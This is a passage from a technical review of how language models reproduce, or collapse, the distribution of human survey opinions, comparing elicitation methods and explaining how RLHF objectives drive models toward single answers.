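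The order of the options also affects the result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, and every model was biased towards whichever option was labelled A. Americans divide almost evenly on the survey's question about sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but a given model's answers had about the same entropy on both questions. Averaging each model's probabilities over the possible orders of the options removed the ordering bias. It still left the base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, close to uniform on every question.

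A near-uniform *q* distorts comparisons between groups. If a researcher compares one model with several populations, a near-uniform *q* is closest to whichever population is most evenly divided. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, this explains which groups the models seemed to represent best, without assuming that those groups wrote more of the training data.

### Counting repeated answers

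A researcher can measure what a model does by asking it the same question many times in separate conversations and counting the replies. This works for answers of any length, and the count includes refusals. The result depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model gives its most probable answer every time, so the replies are all the same whatever probabilities it assigns to other answers.

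Counting sampled answers gives noisy estimates. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) calculated in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* that 30 answers drawn from the true human shares would still differ from those shares by an average total variation distance of 0.115. To correct for this, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, subtract the distance a perfect sampler would get with the same number of draws and call the remainder "excess" total variation.

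Researchers who simulate surveys often vary the prompt as well, a practice called silicon sampling. They describe a different imaginary respondent each time, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, ask for that person's answer, and pool the answers.

### Asking for the percentages

The third method needs only one call, in which the researcher asks the model how a group's answers would divide and requests a reply in a fixed format, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%".

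Stated distributions can have formatting problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, stated usable distributions for 82 of 100 survey questions, and 18 of those 82 were in prose instead of the requested format. A model that rounds to whole percentages will also write 0% for a very rare answer, and log loss then needs smoothing.

Stated percentages also tend to be too even. *Speak vs. Know* measured the entropy of six models' distributions on three opinion datasets, on a scale from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. Human answers averaged 0.75, stated percentages 0.85 and letter probabilities 0.32. This evenness recreates the ranking problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with letter probabilities. Among 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, Mongolia came second in closeness to the stated percentages of OLMo-3.1-32B, which was trained on almost no Mongolian text,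 because Mongolians' answers were nearly evenly split.

The stated percentages also need not match the model's own answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest letter probability on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models.

### The gap between describing and sampling

Meister and colleagues compared the methods on questions from OpinionQA, a set of international polls, and a new survey about which books people would like to read. They asked each model to answer for a group, such as Democrats or men, and measured the total variation distance between its answers and the group's real answers. Besides letters and percentages, they tested having the model write 30 answers in a single reply, as a substitute for repeated calls.

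| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |

Giving every option equal probability scored 0.363. The letter probabilities did worse than that, while the same models' stated percentages did much better. Meister and colleagues called the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. It ranged from 9% extra error for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Opus. Some of the gap comes from representing a distribution with only 30 answers, but that can't explain errors as large as those in the last column.

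A coin test showed that the models' lack of information about public opinion wasn't the whole explanation either. The prompt gave the model the exact bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from that bias, but the 30-flip sequence it generated and the percentage it stated were both much closer.

### A 70–30 target that came back as 100–0

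Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this failure in more detail in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. Their main model was GPT-4o, which was about two years old when the study appeared in July 2026. They told it to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and asked 200 separate times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70% and 30%.

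Results for other targets were similar. When the target was a 50–30–20 split, the model's answers split 98–2–1 after rounding. When the target was 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4, the model always answered 1.

Changing the temperature doesn't help because the letter probabilities are too far apart. On the 70–30 target, A was about 2.5 million times as probable as B. Temperature divides the logarithm of that ratio, so a researcher would need a setting of about 17 to get back to 70–30. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, where the ratio is still about 1,600 to one. Without any instruction about percentages, A was only about 665 times as probable as B, so asking for B 30% of the time had made B less likely.

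Jang and colleagues then tried eight ways of prompting for one answer per call, including worked examples, a warning about the bias and step-by-step reasoning. Across five targets, the average total variation distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. In one of the prompts, the model had to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and then look up the matching answer. For the 70–30 target, any number below 0.7 means A. GPT-4o's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the lookup returned A every time.

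Two prompts brought the distance down to 0.03, one asking for percentages and the other for a list of 20 answers in one reply. The lists weren't really random, because ten separate lists for the same target put their answers in almost the same order. Such a list describes the distribution in letters. Meister and colleagues had counted lists as simulation, whereas Jang and colleagues count them as description, so the "gaps" in the two papers measure different things.

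### The same test on real opinions

Jang and colleagues took 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales. They described 100 imaginary respondents by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked GPT-4o how each one would answer each question. The pooled answers differed from the shares of Pew respondents who chose each answer by a distance of 0.46. When the researchers instead asked once per question what percentage of the public would choose each answer, the distance was 0.22. If 100 answers were drawn at random from the Pew shares, the distance would be about 0.08 at most, so sampling noise explains little of the 0.46.

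The personas might have been a poor sample of the public, so the researchers repeated the test with personas copied from the real people who answered each Pew question. The distance was 0.48, not statistically different from the first result. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's stated percentages were least accurate, they were off by 0.34, while the pooled answers were off by 0.49.

They also tested 100 pairs of a persona and a question, 50 times each. In 57% of the pairs the answer never varied, and in 80% the same answer came up more than nine times in ten. These fixed answers are a problem unless the personas differ enough from each other, because each persona stands for many real people, who disagree. In the Pew gun poll, 43% of Democrats chose "a great deal", but a model that gives the same answer for every Democrat can report only 0% or 100%. Real respondents also don't always answer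 as their descriptions suggest. One of the hardest voters to predict in Ahnert and colleagues' data was a strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Donald Trump.

The 57% is a rough figure because it comes from 20 questions with five personas each. The main comparison has more support, since three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also did better with stated percentages than with pooled personas on the same 100 questions, by 0.14 to 0.28.

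### The error grew at every stage of training

OLMo-2 is useful for locating the problem because its developers released the model after each stage of training. Jang and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on five made-up targets, asking for one answer at a time:

| OLMo-2 after | Average total variation distance from target |
|---|---|
| Learning to predict text (the base model) | 0.236 |
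| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.321 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

The base model was not a good sampler, and each stage of instruction training made it worse. Base models follow bare instructions badly, so the researchers gave the base model three worked examples and the later versions none. To check that the different prompts hadn't caused the decline, they kept the prompt fixed and added the fine-tuning changes to the base model's weights a quarter at a time. The distance again rose, from 0.236 to 0.317. Each stage builds on the one before, so the table can't show how much any stage alone would worsen sampling.

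### Newer models and other methods

Jang and colleagues also tested five newer or larger models on the made-up targets. The averages below are over the same five targets for every model.

| Model | 70–30 target, one answer per call | Average of five targets, one answer per call | Average of five targets, list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
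| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 collapsed the least. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave its most common answer, 73, in 11% of calls, while GPT-4o gave its most common answer, 42, in 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. But Jang and colleagues ran none of these newer models on the OpinionQA questions, so the finding that describing halves the error on real polls comes only from GPT-4o and the small open models.

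Other tests of 2026 models also found poor sampling. In *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), a model passes a problem if a statistical test detects no difference between 100 of its separate answers and draws from the true distribution. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed 15% of 448 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, and no model passed 40%. The far smaller Qwen-3.5-2B passed 18%, so size and general ability don't guarantee good sampling. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports the same gap between understanding a distribution and sampling from it in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Reordering the options in the prompt changed which ones the models favoured.

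Long lists of draws are less reliable than short ones. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions. When each draw was a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed none of the tests. When models gave all 1,000 draws in one reply, the median pass rate was only 7%.

Models don't always match people better when they state percentages. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models came closer to human answers by stating a distribution than by answering repeatedly, but models trained on data about human behaviour tended to do the reverse. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second among all the models on repeated answers and last on stated distributions. This suggests that the gap comes from how developers train general-purpose models rather than from a fixed feature of language models.

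Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods over 32 million simulated answers from ten open models. For matching the answers of subgroups, the percentages a model stated were significantly better than the probabilities it gave to the answer letters on three of four surveys, but not on the one about how Americans voted in 2016. For predicting a particular person's answer, making the model choose a single valid option worked best on most surveys. We would expect this from the theory, since predictions for individuals are graded on whether one answer is right.

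### One rule, three scores

Suppose a population splits 70 to 30, and a researcher scores GPT-4o's three distributions from Jang and colleagues' test against that split. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Source of *q* | *q* | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | (0.70, 0.30) | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Letter probabilities | B has about 4 in 10 million | 4.43 | 0.60 |
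| 200 separate answers | (1, 0) | infinite | 0.60 |

The stated percentages get the best possible score. The other two do worse than a 50/50 prediction, which scores 0.69 on log loss and 0.50 on the Brier score. If a million people asked this model the question, almost all of them would get the answer A, but a researcher who scored only its stated percentages would report a perfect match with the population.

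The proofs about log loss and the Brier score still hold in all three rows, but they apply only to the distribution that the researcher scored. A developer who selects models by scoring their stated percentages will get models that describe opinion well, but she won't be selecting for models whose everyday answers vary.

### Which distribution to score

Stated percentages are usually the right thing to score when the purpose is to estimate how a group divides, as when a researcher pilots a survey or a user asks what Americans think about gun laws. These estimates are only modestly accurate. On the OpinionQA and book questions, GPT-4's percentages were off by 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people guessing how a group would answer. Meister and colleagues found this unimpressive, since people are known to be poor judges of what the other party thinks. If nobody has polled a population, the percentages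 can't be checked beforehand.

A researcher who wants to know what answers users get has to collect repeated answers under users' conditions, with the same instructions, temperature and freedom to reply at length. Letter probabilities are a reasonable shortcut only when the product itself replies with a letter. Unlike counting, though, they can detect answers too rare to appear in the sample.

Simulations that need a separate answer for each imaginary person are harder. Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state the percentages and using a random number generator to draw answers from them. The system's answers then follow the stated percentages, so one score measures both what the model describes and what the system does. But because each answer is drawn independently, the same simulated person could back a gun law on one question and oppose it on the next.

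Jang and colleagues also propose shuffling the options and rewording the question from call to call, which cut GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36. The improvement might have come only from flatter answers, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that shuffling pushes base models towards uniform answers. To test this, Jang and colleagues compared one model's pooled answers with its own stated percentages, and the distance fell from 0.51 to 0.29. But the test only weakly distinguishes a real improvement from flattening, because stated percentages tend to be flat themselves and the pooled answers were then 0.36 from uniform, not much further than from the stated percentages. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

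*Speak vs. Know* proposes mixing the stated percentages with the letter probabilities, with weights chosen so that the mixture's top option usually matches the model's top answer. The two matched on 96% of questions, up from 72%, but the distance from human opinion also rose, from 0.29 to 0.34. The mixture is only something the researcher calculates, so a model can score well on it and still give the same answer to everyone who asks.

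### What to disclose

Ahnert and colleagues note that studies often leave out or only sketch how they obtained their models' answers. The method can affect the score more than the choice of model does. In Meister and colleagues' results, switching GPT-4 from letters to percentages cut its error by 0.32, while the best and worst models on stated percentages differed by only 0.065.

Researchers should therefore name the method next to the score and give the exact prompt, the model version, the temperature and every option order they used. For repeated answers, they should add the number of draws, whether each came from a separate call, and the score a perfect sampler would get with that many draws. For letter probabilities, they should report how much probability fell outside the options and how they filled in missing probabilities. For stated percentages, they should explain how they handled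 replies that didn't parse, didn't add up to 100 or contained a zero. For every method, they should state how they treated refusals, because dropping them can make a model that rarely answers seem to have firm opinions.

Wherever the model will also answer people directly, the report should print both scores and how often the top answers agree.

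## Do trained models collapse or spread as the theory predicts?

Training makes many small changes to a model's internal numbers to improve its score on the training objective. With enough training and a flexible enough model, the probabilities should move towards whatever distribution scores best. A reward for single answers should therefore produce opinion collapse, and log loss on respondents' answers should produce calibrated spread. Real models show both tendencies, though less cleanly than the theory predicts.

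### How a reward turns 60–40 into 100–0

Developers turn a text predictor into a chat assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a number. They then train the language model to write answers with high numbers. The usual reward model sets the share of people who prefer A to B at

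e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)),

where *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the two rewards. If 60% of people prefer A, the difference between the rewards must be ln(0.60/0.40), or ln 1.5, which is about 0.41.

The reward model preserves the disagreement because developers fit it with log loss, but the next stage removes it. The expected reward is *q*(A)*r*(A) + *q*(B)*r*(B), which is linear in *q*, so the language model maximizes it by always giving the answer with the higher reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that this happens even if people split 51% to 49% and the reward model captures that split perfectly.

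A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, which training adjusts. If training slightly widens the gap between the raw scores of A and B, expected reward rises at the rate *q*(A)*q*(B) × 0.41, which is positive whatever the current probabilities are. Training therefore keeps pushing towards A, though more weakly as *q*(A) approaches 1. If a developer instead trains on individual respondents' answers with log loss, the same small change improves the score at the rate 0.60 − *q*(A). Training then pushes towards A when *q*(A) is below 60% and away from A when it is above 60%, and the push vanishes at 60%, the population share.

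The reward's push toward collapse weakens during training but never reverses, so a developer who stops early gets a partly collapsed model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studies planning tasks rather than opinions, but it reports the same steady drift. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, output diversity kept falling as training went on.

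### Adding entropy, or a penalty for moving away

Developers rarely maximise reward alone. One common addition is an entropy bonus, which pays the model for spreading its probability. With a weight of 1, the objective becomes the expected reward plus the entropy of *q*. On the 60–40 question we can set *r*(B) to 0 and *r*(A) to ln 1.5, and each reward then equals ln *p* + ln 2.5 for its option. Substituting these in, the objective becomes

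ln 2.5 − Σ*q* ln(*q*/*p*).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from *q* to *p*, which is lowest when the two match, so the best distribution is 60–40. Always answering A scores 0.41, an even split 0.90 and the matched split 0.92. Xiao and colleagues also proved the converse. Among bonuses that depend only on the probability the model gives an answer, only this bonus, apart from extra terms that don't affect the optimum, recovers the reward model's preferences for every set of rewards.

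The weight has to be exactly 1 because the reward is on a logarithmic scale. With a weight of *w*, the odds of A against B become 1.5 raised to the power 1/*w*. A weight of 0.1 makes the reward count ten times as much relative to the bonus and gives A about 98%.

Standard RLHF uses a different addition, a penalty equal to *w* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained model to the model before this stage. Its purpose is to stop the language model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. At the optimum, moving probability between options must no longer help, which means that *r* − *w* ln(*q*/start) is the same for every option. Solving for *q* gives

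*q* ∝ start × e^(*r*/*w*),

where "start" is the starting model's probability. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and describes the result as the starting model tilted exponentially by the reward.

If the starting model gives A 90% and B 10%, the reward multiplies its 9-to-1 odds by 1.5. The new odds are 13.5 to 1, or about 93% A and 7% B. The table gives the best distribution for other cases on the same 60–40 question.

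| Objective | Starting model | Best probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | any | 100% |
| Reward plus entropy, weight 1 | any | 60% |
| Reward plus entropy, weight 0.1 | any | 98% |
| Reward with Kullback–Leibler penalty, weight 1 | 50–50 | 60% |
| Reward with Kullback–Leibler penalty, weight 1 | 60–40 | 69% |
| Reward with Kullback–Leibler penalty, weight 1 | 90–10 | 93% |
| Reward with Kullback–Leibler penalty, weight 1 | 10–90 | 14% |

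A starting model that already matches the public moves away from it, to 69–31, because the objective counts the public's preference twice. A starting model that leans heavily towards the minority answer keeps most of that lean, so the trained model gives the less popular answer 86% of the time. From a 90–10 start, every penalty weight leaves A above 90%, so none can bring the model back to 60–40. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. They show that replacing Kullback–Leibler divergence with others in the same family doesn't remove the bias.

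### Matching preferences in practice

Xiao and colleagues tested the entropy bonus on two small open models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. They fitted the reward models to about 45,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies, 40% of a public dataset. Their first attempt with OPT-1.3B produced unreadable text. The text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising each word is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. This is probably because there are a huge number of possible replies and almost all of them are gibberish, so a bonus for spreading probability over all replies puts a lot of it on gibberish.

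They then gave the entropy bonus only to replies that were reasonably probable under the starting model, and kept the standard penalty for the rest. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare how the language model and the reward model split probability between two replies, and averaged it over many pairs. With a penalty weight of 1, the average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, cuts of 29% and 41%.

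These are improvements on a poor baseline. A language model that puts all its probability on one reply of a pair gets a divergence of 1.57 when the reward model gives that reply only 21%. The divergence is also measured against the reward model's preferences, not those of a fresh sample of people. Diversity did not clearly rise with the better match. On Llama-2-7B, the reported entropy was lower than under standard RLHF (0.79 against 1.05), but the replies were more than twice as long, so the two figures are hard to compare.

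Xiao and colleagues found that the starting Llama model's relative probabilities for two replies were usually close to 0 or 1, and they suspect that reply length is the cause. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if each word has a probability of about one half, a reply ten words longer is about a thousand times less probable, whichever view it expresses.

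A model can match preferences over replies perfectly and still not match the distribution of opinions. Suppose it can express A in ten equally good wordings and B in only one, and each wording of A has the reward that corresponds to a 60–40 preference over B. The entropy bonus spreads probability over wordings, so A as a whole gets 15 times the probability of B, or 94% of the total. The theorem applies directly to multiple-choice letters and short answers. For essays and advice, a researcher would first have to decide which replies count as the same answer.

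### Tuning helps on consensus and hurts on division

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, ran the broadest test so far of how well models reproduce the spread of human answers. They combined 20 datasets, including OpinionQA, ChaosNLI, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality questionnaires, and tested 45 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. Their score compares the model's error with that of a uniform guess, *u*:

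S = 100 × (1 − TV(*p*, *q*)/TV(*p*, *u*)).

A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and a report further from the distribution of people's answers than a uniform guess scores below 0. In the running example, with *p* = (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), the collapsed report scores −108 and the over-concentrated one −15. If 90% of people gave the first answer and the rest split evenly between the other two, the collapsed report would score 82.

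Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 with about 34.5 each. Most models scored under 20, and nine scored below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so the top score may well be higher now. A score of 40.8 means that the model's distance from the human distributions was roughly 60% of the uniform guess's distance from them. Hu and colleagues interpret it as meaning that the model's distributions were on average closer to uniform than to the human ones, but the score doesn't show this because it doesn't measure the distance between the model and the uniform guess.

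They also compared 13 pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, their term for all the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8 (where 1 is an even split), and became a loss beyond that. For a question with two options, 0.8 is a split of about 76–24. Across 25 groups of questions sorted by entropy, the correlation between disagreement and the gain from tuning was −0.94. It would be weaker across single questions, because averaging within groups hides most of the scatter between them.

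A mediation analysis, which separates the ways one change affects another, found two opposing effects. Tuning improved the score by 6.46 points directly, which Hu and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following, and worsened it by 1.74 points by making the distributions more concentrated, so it helped on average.

Reward training would produce this pattern, but it could also arise without it. A text predictor that gave every option equal probability would score 0 on every question. Any more confident model would beat it on consensus questions and could easily lose to it on divided ones, even if the text predictor had no information about public opinion. The untuned models were close to this baseline. The best of them scored 15.9, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that base models gave nearly uniform answers to census questions. The formula also magnifies errors on divided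 questions. A total variation distance of 0.15 scores about 74 on the 90% question but about −26 on the gun question, because a uniform guess there is only 0.12 away from the public.

Differences in elicitation further complicate the comparison. Hu and colleagues read the letter probabilities of untuned models but asked tuned models for percentages, reasoning that each method suited its models best. The difference between the two groups therefore reflects both training and method. The benchmark also scored tuned models on their descriptions of a divided public, which usually match the public much better than their separate answers do.

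Hu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Log loss minimises the divergence from people to the model, which heavily penalises missing an answer that people give. RLHF minimises the divergence from the model to a target, so the model can leave out some answers as long as it stays within the popular ones. But both divergences are zero only at the target, so the direction makes no difference if the model can match the target exactly, as it can in principle on a multiple-choice question. A simpler explanation, based on the table above, is that the target itself is more concentrated than the public's answers.

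The direction does matter when the model is too simple to reach the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained toy models that choose each symbol by looking only at the one before, and rewarded only valid sequences. In all eight runs, each from a different random starting model, nearly every output became valid, entropy fell towards zero, and the model finished further from the target than other models of the same type. One of those other models was far closer to the target but produced valid sequences only 43% of the time. Large language models are far more flexible, but they use the same parameters for millions of questions and can't fit them all exactly, so some of this may carry over to them.

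### Twenty answers to the same dilemma

SimBench's percentages don't show what models would tell users. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied the advice models give. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Ten people chose an action for each dilemma. The researchers then asked 25 models for advice 20 times per dilemma at a temperature of 1. The models replied in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of the two actions.

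Where people split about evenly, the models' 20 replies agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. Some agreement is inevitable with so few replies, but 20 flips of a fair coin produce an average majority of only about 59%. The prompt told the models to commit to one action, which rules out hedged replies, but it didn't require them to choose the same action every time.

Different models also mostly gave the same advice. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten models from different families, agreement never fell below 83%, even on the most divided dilemmas. If each model had settled on an action at random, the majority among the ten replies would have averaged about 62%. Reward maximisation explains why each model settles on one answer but not why so many settle on the same one when the public has no clear favourite. Similar training text, similar preference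 data or developers' shared ideas of good advice could each lead models to the same answer.

A collapsed model can also settle on the unpopular answer. On dilemmas where at least eight of the ten people agreed, some leading models recommended the opposite action in 15–20% of cases, and the small models did so far more often. RLHF can cause this if the reward model ranks the unpopular action higher, or if the starting model leaned strongly towards it, as in the 10–90 row of the table. Such a model does worse on accuracy as well as on log loss.

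### Training on the spread itself

If the objective causes collapse, training on people's answers with a proper score should undo it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, a small workshop study, used log loss to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model's answer-letter probabilities on the share of people giving each answer in OpinionQA. On questions kept out of training, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's and people's answer distributions fell from 0.22 to 0.13.

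The same study compared this with changing the temperature, which can flatten a distribution but can't reorder its options. Using one temperature for all questions brought the distance to 0.17, and using the human answers to choose a separate temperature for each question brought it to 0.11. The trained model came close to 0.11 without seeing the answers to the test questions, so it had learned something about opinion beyond being less confident. Training on one topic, such as politics, also improved the match on others in almost every combination of eight topics.

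The side effects were harder to predict. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with one right answer per question, the model trained on opinions did worse on nearly all of the 15 subjects shown. One suggested cause is that training on answer letters disturbed how the model uses letters everywhere. A second model, trained on free-text answers from *Family Feud*, improved on MMLU but got worse at writing, cutting off about a third of its short stories and telling jokes without punchlines. Although training corrected the opinion-trained model's letter probabilities, its free-form replies, including those on the death penalty and universal healthcare, were not noticeably different from before.

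This kind of training doesn't inherently reduce top-answer accuracy. In theory a matched model loses none, and Kohli found no significant difference on ChaosNLI. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) found small gains in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They had about six people label each handwritten or synthetic image with the digits it might show, then trained small networks on either the majority label or soft labels, which keep the spread of the answers.

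| Images on which people disagreed (LeNet network) | Trained on majority label | Trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Handwritten digits, divergence from human labels | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Synthetic digits, accuracy | 60.7% | 65.1% |
| Synthetic digits, divergence from human labels | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Asking more people both corrects mistaken labels and adds information about disagreement, and earlier comparisons often mixed up these two benefits. Pavlovic and colleagues separated them by training on the new majority labels as a control, and most of the gain on disputed images remained. However, blurry digits are a mild form of disagreement, and the researchers warn against assuming the same results for language tasks.

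In *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) corrected models' outputs without changing the models. They used part of the human answers to fit a regression that converts a model's probabilities into better estimates of the share of people who gave each answer. Across 15 models and three surveys, this raised the Wasserstein-based alignment score in 95% of settings, by 16.3% on average. As few as five questions with known human answers were enough to fit the regression, but it made the match worse for some groups.

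Some of the improvement may have little to do with the language models. On the World Values Survey questions without demographic prompts, nine of the 15 corrected scores reported for the five main models were exactly 80.3, even though the probabilities came from different models and methods. Most likely, the regression had learned to predict nearly the same shares every time. Such a correction can improve the average score while discarding the information in the model's probabilities.

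Training a model to match a distribution can also go wrong if the developer chooses the loss carelessly. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains on the divergence from the model to the sampled shares, which is infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer missing from the sample. Arabi and colleagues, who train models to sample from the distributions the models state, proved that total variation has a similar problem when measured on small batches of the model's own answers. In their example, one answer has 90% and many rare answers share the other 10%. A model that never gives the rare answers is 0.100 from the target, while a perfect sampler's batches are on average 0.106 away because of sampling noise, so training on this measure would favour dropping the rare answers.

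### Rewarding a stated probability

Reinforcement learning can produce calibrated spread if the model's answer is a probability. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models as automated raters that compare two replies. The raters gave the probability that a person would prefer reply B. The reward was 1 minus the squared difference between that probability and one person's vote, coded as 1 for reply B and 0 for the other reply.

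This objective is still linear in the probabilities of the model's possible answers, so the best model still always gives the same answer, but that answer is now the true share. If 60% prefer B, always writing "0.60" scores 0.76 on average, "0.50" scores 0.75 and "1.00" scores 0.60. A model that wrote "1.00" 60% of the time and "0.00" the rest would report the right share on average but would score only 0.52. Li and colleagues proved that any randomness in the reported number lowers the expected reward. Collapse does no harm here because the single answer states how people are divided.

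They trained two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on 50,000 comparisons with one vote each.

| Rater | Squared error against vote shares | Agreement with majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, asked for a probability | 0.126 | 77.7% |
| Gemma, trained on the Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% |
| Gemma, trained on the log reward | 0.093 | 85.5% |
| Qwen, asked for a probability | 0.182 | 67.2% |
| Qwen, trained on the Brier reward | 0.089 | 85.8% |
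| Qwen, trained on the log reward | 0.119 | 82.4% |

Both proper rewards lowered the error and raised agreement with the majority, so again accuracy did not fall. The Brier reward beat the log reward on both models, which the theory doesn't predict, since the two have the same optimum apart from a small clipping that keeps the log reward finite. With a proper score, spreading the same number of votes over more questions can also help. Training on one vote for each of 50,000 comparisons worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on ten votes for each of 5,000.

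A squared error of 0.076 still corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, though this is partly noise from having only ten votes per test question. More importantly, the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing different personas. Language models vary their answers too little when they play personas, so the vote shares may differ from those of real people. On a separate set of human-labelled comparisons, however, the trained Gemma agreed with people 73% of the time, more than any other rater tested, including GPT-4.

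### What the objectives don't explain

RLHF is not the only reason models sample poorly. Jang and colleagues found that the error grew through OLMo-2's training stages, but the base model was already a poor sampler. This is partly because log loss trains a base model to match its training text, which represents a different population from survey respondents. For example, a web page that prints a question about guns rarely continues with a randomly chosen American's answer.

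Coin flips are harder to explain. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flip a coin 200 times in separate calls, and it gave heads 85% of the time. People aren't divided over heads and tails, so a reward has no majority preference to exaggerate. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models reproduced people's biases about random sequences and often amplified them. Imitating text could explain the bias, if people who write out imaginary coin flips tend to start with heads, and later stages of training might amplify it. Nobody has yet separated these two effects for GPT-4o.

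Telling GPT-4o the target had made its sampling worse on the 70–30 split, and the effect was stronger when Jang and colleagues gave it five options with shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Without the shares in the prompt, its two most probable answers were equally likely. With them, the top answer was more than eight million times as probable as the next. One guess is that training to follow instructions has taught the model to treat a list of probabilities as a question about which option is best. Neither the linear reward nor the Kullback–Leibler penalty predicts this effect, because both describe how probability should move between answers to a fixed prompt, not how a model generalises to a request for randomness.

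Finally, an objective determines which distribution is best, but a model may lack the information to find it. In SimBench, scores rose steadily with model size, and across eight models they correlated at 0.94 with a hard test of general knowledge. Extra reasoning made little difference. Llama-3.1-70B scored 16.6 after ordinary instruction tuning. Centaur, a version of the model trained on psychology experiments, scored 8.5, even though it kept more of the spread on divided questions.

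## Which idea of alignment does each score assume?

When people disagree, a model could be right to give everyone the same answer or to divide its answers as people do. A researcher who picks a score is also picking a view on which the model should do.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three ways for a model to be pluralistic, meaning that it can represent a range of human values and perspectives.

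A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a group of people if it is as likely to give each response as that group is. This is calibrated spread in the answers the model gives.

A model has steerable pluralism if its responses faithfully reflect whichever perspective a user asks for, such as that of a culture, a political philosophy or a value.

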